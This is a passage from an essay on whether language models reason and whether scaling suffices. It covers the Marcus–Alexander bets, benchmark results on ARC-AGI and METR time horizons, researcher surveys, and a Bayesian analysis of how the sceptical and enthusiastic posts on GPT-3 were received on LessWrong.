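- 66% that by 2030 one would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning;
- 90% that the first system most people accept as artificial general intelligence (AGI) would descend in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3;
- 66% that it would also do without deliberately added symbolic components of the kind Marcus favours;
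- 40% that it would need no further paradigm shift at all, beyond the minimum required to handle more than short pieces of text.

Marcus put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90%, and the chance that it needs symbol manipulation at 80%. He accepted the last two forecasts as bets. He compared his 80% with 34% for Alexander, but the gap may be wider. The 34% is the remainder from Alexander's 66% forecast, which also required the system to descend from deep learning. Alexander thought that was only 90% likely, so his probability for symbolic components could be as low as 24%.

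Neither bet can be settled until most people agree that AGI exists, and even then people may disagree about what counts as a paradigm shift. Marcus said he would count a language model used as one component of a larger system with a memory it can read and write as a shift. Training a model by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning keeps the same network but changes how developers teach it, and the two men had not agreed whether such a change would count.

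### The bet over pictures

Alexander made one bet that was settled, though it was about image generators. A reader, Vitor, had argued that such systems could not combine objects as instructed without a real model of the world. The two agreed on five prompts, such as an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick. In June 2025 the best available system would draw ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail.

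In September 2022, Alexander claimed an early victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, saying that Google's Imagen had got three scenes right. Readers disagreed, and professional raters at the data company Surge judged only one to be right. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) gives the later results.

| Date | Image system | Scenes right (of 5) | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
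| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Gwern |

The terms were generous, since a system that drew each scene correctly only one time in ten would have had about a 77% chance of winning. GPT-4o did much better, getting all five scenes right at the first attempt, according to Alexander. But he had expected such problems to disappear within a few months, and it took three years. Prediction market users were also too optimistic, putting the chance of a win by the end of 2023 at 62%.

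In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered combining parts into wholes. The prompts had been public for three years, so GPT-4o might have trained on them. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had reported a similar failure with a fox that had to wear lipstick, read a newspaper and carry a basketball and a raven.

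The new prompts were also much more complicated than the old ones, so these failures don't show that GPT-4o had memorised the old ones. A better test is a new prompt about as difficult as the old ones. Marcus mentions one, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, and GPT-4o drew it correctly. One picture is not much evidence, but it suggests a real ability that breaks down as the number of details grows. Marcus predicted that failures of this kind would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

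The bet is only indirectly relevant to whether language models reason. It mainly shows that a system's failure on particular prompts was a poor guide to what its successors would do.

### Other predictions from 2020 and 2021

In an essay that appeared in November 2021, nost predicted that larger language models would be highly useful but banal, and would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. nost expected them to sound more like they were reasoning abstractly, but to stay weak at it relative to their other abilities, and expected little to come of it. By the time the essay appeared, nost no longer fully endorsed everything in it.

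The prediction about abstract reasoning was wrong about today's systems, which no longer have an obvious weakness there. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, the best system scored about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version. But nost was predicting what would happen as language models got larger, and developers have since changed how they train them, so the result doesn't refute the claim that size alone would add nothing new.

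A commenter in the 2020 discussion predicted that a model 10 to 100 times larger than GPT-3 would handle calculus from a few examples. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores of 4 out of 5 for GPT-4 and 1 for GPT-3.5 on the Advanced Placement calculus exam, which American students take for university credit. The prediction was right about the ability, but OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, so outsiders can't check that part. This is some of the better evidence for scaling alone, because GPT-4 came before the reasoning models and, on the multiple-choice parts of such exams, its base model did about as well as the version with further training. But calculus is a standard school subject, so the result is better evidence that GPT-4 learned mathematics than that it reasons generally.

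Enthusiasts were less reliable at predicting scale itself. Vitor reminded Alexander that in 2020 he had expected models with 100 trillion parameters, nearly 600 times the size of GPT-3, by about 2022. No model close to that size had appeared by then.

In a later review of the 2020 post, Nostalgebraist said it had seemed obvious that nobody would use few-shot prompts in practice, and that OpenAI's decision to sell access to GPT-3 for use with such prompts had come as a complete surprise. Nostalgebraist still defended most of the post's criticisms.

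In *scaling hypothesis revisited* (2022), Gwern expected large gains from better ways of using models. He singled out having a model write an inner monologue before it answers and training it on the best of its own outputs. This was a good forecast, because developers now rely heavily on both. It also implied that size would not be the only source of progress.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is now the closest thing to Nostalgebraist's proposed test of invented arithmetic. It consists of small interactive games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games.

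When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores from September. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects every model to the games in the same way, and 99.9% on a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's input over a long game. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

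Scores this high are strong evidence against pure recall, because a system that only recalled similar text would have little chance in a game whose rules nobody had told it. They are weaker evidence against a system that has learned many patterns from similar games. Developers have known the format since at least March and could have trained their models on thousands of games in the same style.

The spring scores are a reason to take that possibility seriously. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's original set of picture puzzles. A preview version of the same model scored 0.37% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Whatever it had learned about the puzzles did not carry over to the games, although the games also require exploration and memory that a single puzzle does not. If the best models again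 start near zero on the next new format, much of their success on ARC-AGI-3 probably came from practice with that kind of task, but high starting scores would make that explanation much less likely.

### What scale, training and tools each contributed

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 show most clearly what changed. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, reports them in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, after four years of larger models and better data. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had included the benchmark's public training puzzles in o3's training data, which explains some of the rise.

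This is evidence against the idea that scaling text prediction alone would produce a general reasoner, at least at the sizes developers had reached by 2024. It isn't proof, because the older models had to answer with little or no working, and nobody knows what a base model 100 times larger would have done. Reasoning training also starts from a base model, so it may depend on abilities the base model gained from scale.

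The discussion between janus and nost helps explain why longer written working makes such a difference. A base model adds each word it produces to its input, then continues as if its mistakes were correct. nost said that in people, one part of the mind produces plausible arguments while another criticises them and throws most of them away. GPT-3 seemed to have only the first part, and nost doubted that transformers would develop the second internally.

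A model that checks its working can repair some of its errors. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, then notices and fixes a share d of its mistakes. Its accuracy per step becomes

1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps correctly. If it also fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, its accuracy per step rises to 99.9% and its chance of completing all 100 steps rises to 90%. A larger model that made a tenth as many mistakes would get the same result without checking its work, so we can't tell from the final score whether an improvement came from scale or from checking.

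In 2022, prompting a model to write out its reasoning was not enough to ensure a correct answer. Davis told GPT-3 to think step by step and asked when a cow that had died yesterday would be alive again. GPT-3 allowed a few hours for the burial and nine months for the birth of a new cow, and answered nine months. Written steps help only if the model can distinguish good steps from bad ones, which is part of what reinforcement learning trains.

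Measurements on longer tasks don't separate these causes. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. These figures predate a correction that lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. If each model made mistakes at a constant rate per minute of work, GPT-4's rate would be roughly 50 to 60 times GPT-5's. GPT-5 had reasoning training and GPT-4 did not, so the difference can't be attributed to scale alone.

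Tools and surrounding software account for another part. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose 37 points, from 62.7% to 99.9%, after a change in how software managed its input. The model itself did not change. This fits a complaint about GPT-3 from Andrey Kurenkov, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who thought AI almost certainly needed a paradigm shift because GPT-3 had no memory outside the network. The 62.7% is the better guide to what the model contributes in any setting, though the 99.9% is good evidence of what Astra can do with this software.

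None of these results supports the claim that GPT-3 itself was a general reasoner. Its 0% on ARC-AGI-1 is only modest evidence against that claim, because it had to answer immediately and read the coloured grids as text.

### Sceptics and forecasters in 2026

Leading sceptics have not changed their minds. *AGI has arrived* (Expansión, September 2026) reported that Marcus disputed that Astra is AGI. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026) quoted LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Both judge systems by a higher standard than general reasoning, so someone could accept that Astra can work out unfamiliar rules and still agree with them.

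In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would do better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, said 2047. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The community estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus in July 2026 was that the first general AI system, defined less strictly, would arrive in October 2032.

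## How arguments for and against limits of scaling were received

The opinions of experts and forecasters are better evidence about language models if both sides of the argument got a fair hearing. If readers scrutinise the arguments for one conclusion and accept those for the other without much thought, their opinion is a poor guide to which is right. Sceptics and enthusiasts have each complained that their own arguments were held to the stricter standard.

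### The reception of the 2020 post

*GPT-3: a disappointing paper* began as two informal Tumblr posts. In the first, Nostalgebraist (2020) answered a question about how GPT-3 compared with GPT-2, and admitted not having read the GPT-3 paper very carefully. The combined version then appeared on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI where readers vote posts and comments up or down.

One reader noticed that the post had earned fewer points per vote than the blogger's earlier ones, and attributed this to many downvotes. The reader thought these were undeserved and called the post well-written, well-reasoned and civil. According to dxu, the most upvoted comment at the time was by Daniel Kokotajlo, who has since become known for forecasting AI progress. He replied that the GPT-2 paper had predicted that larger models would have more impressive and general abilities, and that OpenAI had now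 confirmed the prediction.

Readers might have downvoted the post for its conclusion, its dismissive title or its mistakes, and we can't tell which from the votes. One reader who disagreed with much of the post upvoted it anyway, explaining that their excitement about GPT-3 would be hollow if they did not welcome criticism of it. The reader who defended the post was not neutral. They had founded an AI company, believed that scaling existing systems would not lead to AGI, and had noticed the downvotes because their own post on a related subject had done badly.

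Gwern was the harshest critic. He complained that Nostalgebraist had missed some of the paper's graphs and cared only about a handful of favourite tasks, and compared the blogger to "Reviewer #3", the stock figure in academic jokes who finds petty faults in other people's papers. Nostalgebraist asked what Gwern saw as the paper's main significance. Gwern took the question as feigned ignorance and accused the blogger of "extreme bad faith". Another reader called this reply antagonistic and uncharitable, and Nostalgebraist said the question had been sincere.

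In a later copy of the thread, Gwern's accusation appears to have a score of −20, while dxu's long criticism of how Nostalgebraist read the graphs has 23. Both attacked the sceptical side, so voters were not simply rewarding anyone who defended scaling.

### Predictions and "hype management"

dxu asked Nostalgebraist for predictions, charging that a review without them was only hindsight. But the enthusiasts could not have met the same standard. dxu wrote that "neither you nor anyone else could have predicted" the shape of the curves, and in *The Scaling Hypothesis* Gwern says he knows of nobody who predicted quantitatively where the new abilities would appear. Gwern had expected the gains from scale to be fading by about 100 billion parameters. The prediction that Kokotajlo credited to OpenAI was too vague to fail easily, since almost any improvement would count as more impressive.

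Bolder claims on the other side got less attention. One commenter called GPT-3 "the first ever proto-AGI" and said it was on track to become superintelligent in everything that matters. Someone asked why the commenter was so sure that GPT-3 could infer rules, and Kokotajlo then argued in the commenter's support. Nobody demanded a list of past predictions, although the commenter volunteered one about calculus. This difference is only weak evidence of a double standard, because comments get fewer readers than posts and the thread contains only a few such cases.

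Nostalgebraist had also admitted to writing in a critical tone to stop hype before it spread. A reader found such "hype management" annoying. They liked hearing what an expert in language processing thought of the paper, but liked the attempt to influence the community's beliefs less. Nostalgebraist agreed with much of this and said the only aim had been to leave people with fewer false beliefs.

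The reader's complaint is reasonable. If a critic would sound equally disappointed by a paper they privately thought was decent, their disappointment is little evidence that the paper is bad. Nostalgebraist said in the comments that it was "a perfectly decent scaling-up-transformers paper", which is much milder than the word "disappointing" in the title. Readers should discount enthusiasm for the same reason when a writer is trying to get people's attention. *The Scaling Hypothesis* proclaims "all honor to the fanatics, shame and humiliation to the critics", which isn't a neutral estimate either.

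### The author's review and the later essay

In a review of the post, Nostalgebraist wrote that the very critical comments had raised serious doubts about whether to keep writing such posts for LessWrong. The review links to a conversation about this with a reader of the blog. Nostalgebraist continued and found that later posts were well received even when they repeated the same arguments. Nostalgebraist wrote, "I am curious what explains this difference, and have no good hypotheses."

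A reader suggested that, if Nostalgebraist had the 2021 essay *larger language models may disappoint you* in mind, its argument was quite different from that of the 2020 post, because the post was about the GPT-3 paper and the essay was about GPT-3 itself. Nostalgebraist replied that both relied on the claim that few-shot results are "philosophically confusing and numerically unimpressive", which many commenters had rejected in 2020. The 2020 post concluded that the paper was disappointing, while the essay concluded that nobody yet understood GPT-3's abilities well and that researchers should test them by other methods.

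Both have a point. The premise was the same, but the new conclusion was much easier to accept for readers who expected great things of GPT-3. If prompting is a poor way to measure a model, GPT-3 might be far more capable than its scores suggested. In the essay, nost compares the paper to a report on a superintelligent alien that gives only the alien's average IQ score when blind drunk and playing eight games of chess.

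The essay also had a different tone. It was an unfinished draft, and its author warned readers that it would disappoint them. The author took a position between people who were too impressed by scaling and people who were not impressed enough, and accepted all but the last step of the enthusiasts' argument.

Nostalgebraist's 2020 post may also have gained respect over time. LessWrong's members review older posts each year, and the voting results for 2020, published in February 2022, link to it.

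### Beliefs about scaling among researchers

*The Scaling Hypothesis* suggests that sceptics faced far less scrutiny outside such forums. Gwern recalls that eminent researchers spent the years around 2015 explaining why deep learning would soon hit its limits. He writes that they were wrong and that he knows of few who admitted it. He asks anyone still certain that AGI is decades away, "Did you predict—in writing—capabilities like GPT-3?" dxu asked Nostalgebraist much the same question, and Gwern complains that the experts never had to answer it.

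He anticipates the excuse they would make, "I can get that much with finetuning, anyway I predicted it all along", which sounds a lot like Nostalgebraist's position. But someone can hold that position honestly, and Nostalgebraist came to prefer fine-tuning by using it.

Gwern's essay is a polemic, and he does not count how many experts made such forecasts or how many later changed their minds. His better evidence is what organisations did. In late October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, he knew of no new model that exceeded even 17 billion parameters, a tenth of GPT-3's size. If other laboratories had believed in scaling as strongly as OpenAI did, they might have hurried to build one. But five months is a short time to build such a model, and a company might not announce one until it was ready.

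In the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey, Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing whether they agreed with various statements and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in the field. On average, respondents had guessed that 47% would agree.

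This result helps to explain why both sides felt outnumbered. Gwern was right that few researchers believed in scaling to that extent. But a sceptic who thought nearly half the field did would naturally have felt under pressure, even though sceptics were a large majority, at least on this question. The most confident enthusiasts may have been the easiest to notice.

However, the statement was strong, and a researcher could reject it while still expecting larger models to reason much better than GPT-3. A few hundred people answered, so random sampling error is only about two percentage points. Self-selection is a larger source of uncertainty, because people with strong feelings about the direction of their field may have been more willing to take the survey.

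In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. We can't compare this directly with the 17% because the two surveys asked different people about different goals. "Current approaches" was also ambiguous by 2025, since some respondents may have included reinforcement learning on long written reasoning and others may have meant only text prediction.

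In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when AI would outperform most professionals. An expert could give an early date because they expected a new method soon, so the answers don't show how many believed in scaling.

None of these surveys included a question on whether a language model can work out problems in unfamiliar domains. Majority opinion on that question would be useful evidence if the respondents had reached their views independently and had a good forecasting record. But researchers read the same papers and talk to each other, so the opinions of 300 sceptics provide much less than 300 times as much evidence as the opinion of one.

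### Pinker and Aaronson

In June 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had a much friendlier argument. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), a post on Aaronson's blog, contains an essay by Pinker, Aaronson's response and Pinker's reply. Both had been part of an email discussion with Marcus, Davis and Alexander.

Pinker separated the cognitive science question of whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does from the engineering question of whether scaling up such models is the way to build better AI. He saw the failures that Marcus and Davis collected as tests of the scientific hypothesis, so he thought it fair for them to keep inventing harder examples, as scientists do with any theory. He did not accept that they had to rest their case on one fixed set.

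He had other evidence against the hypothesis. GPT-3 needed half a trillion words of training text, which he estimated was equivalent to 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak quite well after three years. A partly trained model does not produce anything like baby talk. Hearing children of deaf parents don't learn to speak from radio or television, so children evidently need a social setting, whereas GPT-3 learned without one.

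This is strong evidence that GPT-3 is a poor model of the human mind, but it has little to do with whether a language model can reason. A system might need thousands of times more text than a child and still learn to apply rules to unfamiliar problems. Pinker recognised this, noting that aeroplanes and other machines can match or exceed natural systems while working differently.

Aaronson was interested in the engineering question. He thought the two sides agreed about most of the facts. Both said that GPT-3 was astonishing and that it was ultimately only a text predictor with no proper model of the world, but one side emphasised its limits and the other emphasised how astonishing it was.

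Pinker and Aaronson disagreed mainly over whether "general intelligence" means anything. Pinker defined intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment, so in his view there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. Aaronson had no definition, but he thought anyone would call a computer simulation of Einstein superintelligent if it ran a thousand times faster than the original. Pinker objected that a thousandfold speed-up hardly helps a search through an exponentially large number of possible theories. Aaronson replied that the simulation would have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts even without the speed-up.

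Aaronson's reply answers that objection. But as he said himself, his example shows at most that such a system is possible. It gives no reason to think that larger language models are a step towards it.

Pinker did address the engineering question. He doubted that larger models would avoid GPT-3's blunders, and argued that because GPT-3 was not set up to express intentions, nobody used it to answer email or write legal briefs. People now use language models for both, so the lack of such uses in 2022 was not good evidence of a limit. Pinker also admitted that GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what a large network could do, a kind of admission Gwern said he rarely saw.

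To explain the heated rhetoric, Aaronson compared it to early reactions to COVID. In February 2020, sensible people felt a duty to explain why a simple extrapolation of cases must be wrong. In March, the same sort of people accepted the extrapolation and rushed to prepare. One more argument or example could move someone from the first reaction to the second. He noted that the first is often the better one, as it was with many outbreaks that died out.

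Acting on a threshold can also make people with similar beliefs disagree sharply. If precautions are warranted above a probability of 10%, someone who estimates 8% will call them alarmist and someone who estimates 12% will call them urgent. Aaronson noticed that the probabilities Marcus and Alexander gave for their bets differed much less than their rhetoric did.

### Why the two posts fared differently

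LessWrong's high prior for scaling can't by itself explain why the 2021 essay was received differently from the 2020 post, because that prior stayed the same. In the 2021 essay, nost still describes many people there as seriously worried that the first superhuman AI will be a model like GPT. The prior probably made readers more critical of the 2020 post, but it should have made them critical of the essay too, unless they found its conclusion easier to accept.

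Motivated scepticism means looking harder for flaws in an argument because its conclusion is unwelcome. Gwern's second comment may be an example, since it attacked Nostalgebraist's honesty instead of explaining what the paper had shown. But most of dxu's objections were about particular graphs and claims, and a reader with no stake in the conclusion could have raised them.

Nostalgebraist's argument also improved. Nostalgebraist had at first overlooked an important graph, spent time on whether the model deserved the name GPT-3, and called the paper about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable, a claim later withdrawn. Nostalgebraist's review says that the later essay covers the same ground "more carefully". Timing also helped, because the later essay could draw on experiments with prompts that nobody had done in May 2020, when readers could do little more than argue about the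 paper's graphs.

Tone probably had a large effect, since readers seem to have punished Gwern's rudeness even though he was defending the more popular view. But nostalgebraist was right to be unsure, because the two posts differed in tone, timing, quality and conclusion, and two posts are too few to measure how much each contributed. The differences between the posts themselves are enough to explain why they were received differently, so their reception gives little reason to believe that LessWrong was unfair to sceptics in general.

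### When closer scrutiny is legitimate

It can be rational to check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one. Suppose 90% of models that can reason pass a reasoning test, as do 10% of models that can't. The table shows how likely a result is to be misleading for two readers who trust the test equally but start with different priors.

| Prior that the model reasons | Chance that a success is misleading | Chance that a failure is misleading |
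|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 3% | 31% |

Sceptics and enthusiasts should both spend most of their time checking the results they didn't expect, which are successes for sceptics and failures for enthusiasts. They may suspect each other of bias even though both are applying the same rule to the same test.

A success should still raise the sceptic's probability from 5% to about 32%, a figure that already allows for misleading successes. If they stay at 5% because they think the result is probably a fluke, they are counting their low prior twice. The enthusiast makes the same mistake by staying at 80% after a failure, which should lower their probability to about 31%.

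Selective checking can also bias the evidence. If 50 reported successes and 50 reported failures each include ten with hidden flaws, an enthusiast who checks only the failures will discard ten of them and be left with 50 results to 40 in favour of reasoning, although the evidence was evenly balanced. A sceptic who checks only the successes will be left with 50 to 40 against it, so the two will disagree more after reading the same reports.

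They can avoid this without checking everything. The enthusiast who has found flaws in a fifth of the failures should assume that about a fifth of the successes are flawed too, which brings the tally back to 40 to 40. Looking harder at one side becomes a double standard when people forget to make this allowance, or when they would have accepted the same method if it had produced the opposite result.

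By this test, dxu was entitled to question Nostalgebraist closely, because someone who expects scaling to continue should be surprised by a claim that its results have been disappointing. The demand for past predictions is harder to defend unless dxu would also have demanded them from an enthusiast who found the paper impressive. Sceptical researchers were also entitled to examine GPT-3's successes closely in 2020, but if Gwern is right, many had failed to predict earlier successes and had not become less confident as a result.

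### What a fair comparison would require

Testing whether LessWrong treated sceptics unfairly would require many posts about scaling from the same period, chosen without looking at their scores. An editor would remove the authors' names and even out the tone, and people with different views would then rate the quality of each argument. If sceptical posts had lower LessWrong scores than enthusiastic ones of equal quality, readers were probably reacting to the conclusion.

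It would be cleaner to run an experiment in which two groups read the same description of a test, with the results reversed in one version, and judge how good the method was. Some difference between the groups' judgments would be legitimate, since a surprising result is more likely to be a mistake. The researchers would therefore have to ask for each reader's prior beforehand and check whether the judgments differed more than the priors could justify.

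Dialogues offer a rougher check. *Will scaling work?* argues both sides through two invented characters, Believer and Skeptic, so the tone and the author's reputation are the same for both, though the author may still write better lines for one of them. Real opponents can avoid that problem by talking directly. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* praises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for inviting François Chollet, who disagreed with him about scaling, and debating him in good faith, even though the post's author also disagreed with Patel.

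Testing Gwern's complaint about experts would require a different kind of study. Researchers would choose a group of scientists before looking at what they had said, collect every forecast the group had published on either side, and score them by the same rules. They would also need to report how many forecasts were too vague to score, because a critic who never gives a date and an enthusiast who promises only "more impressive" models can't be shown to be wrong.
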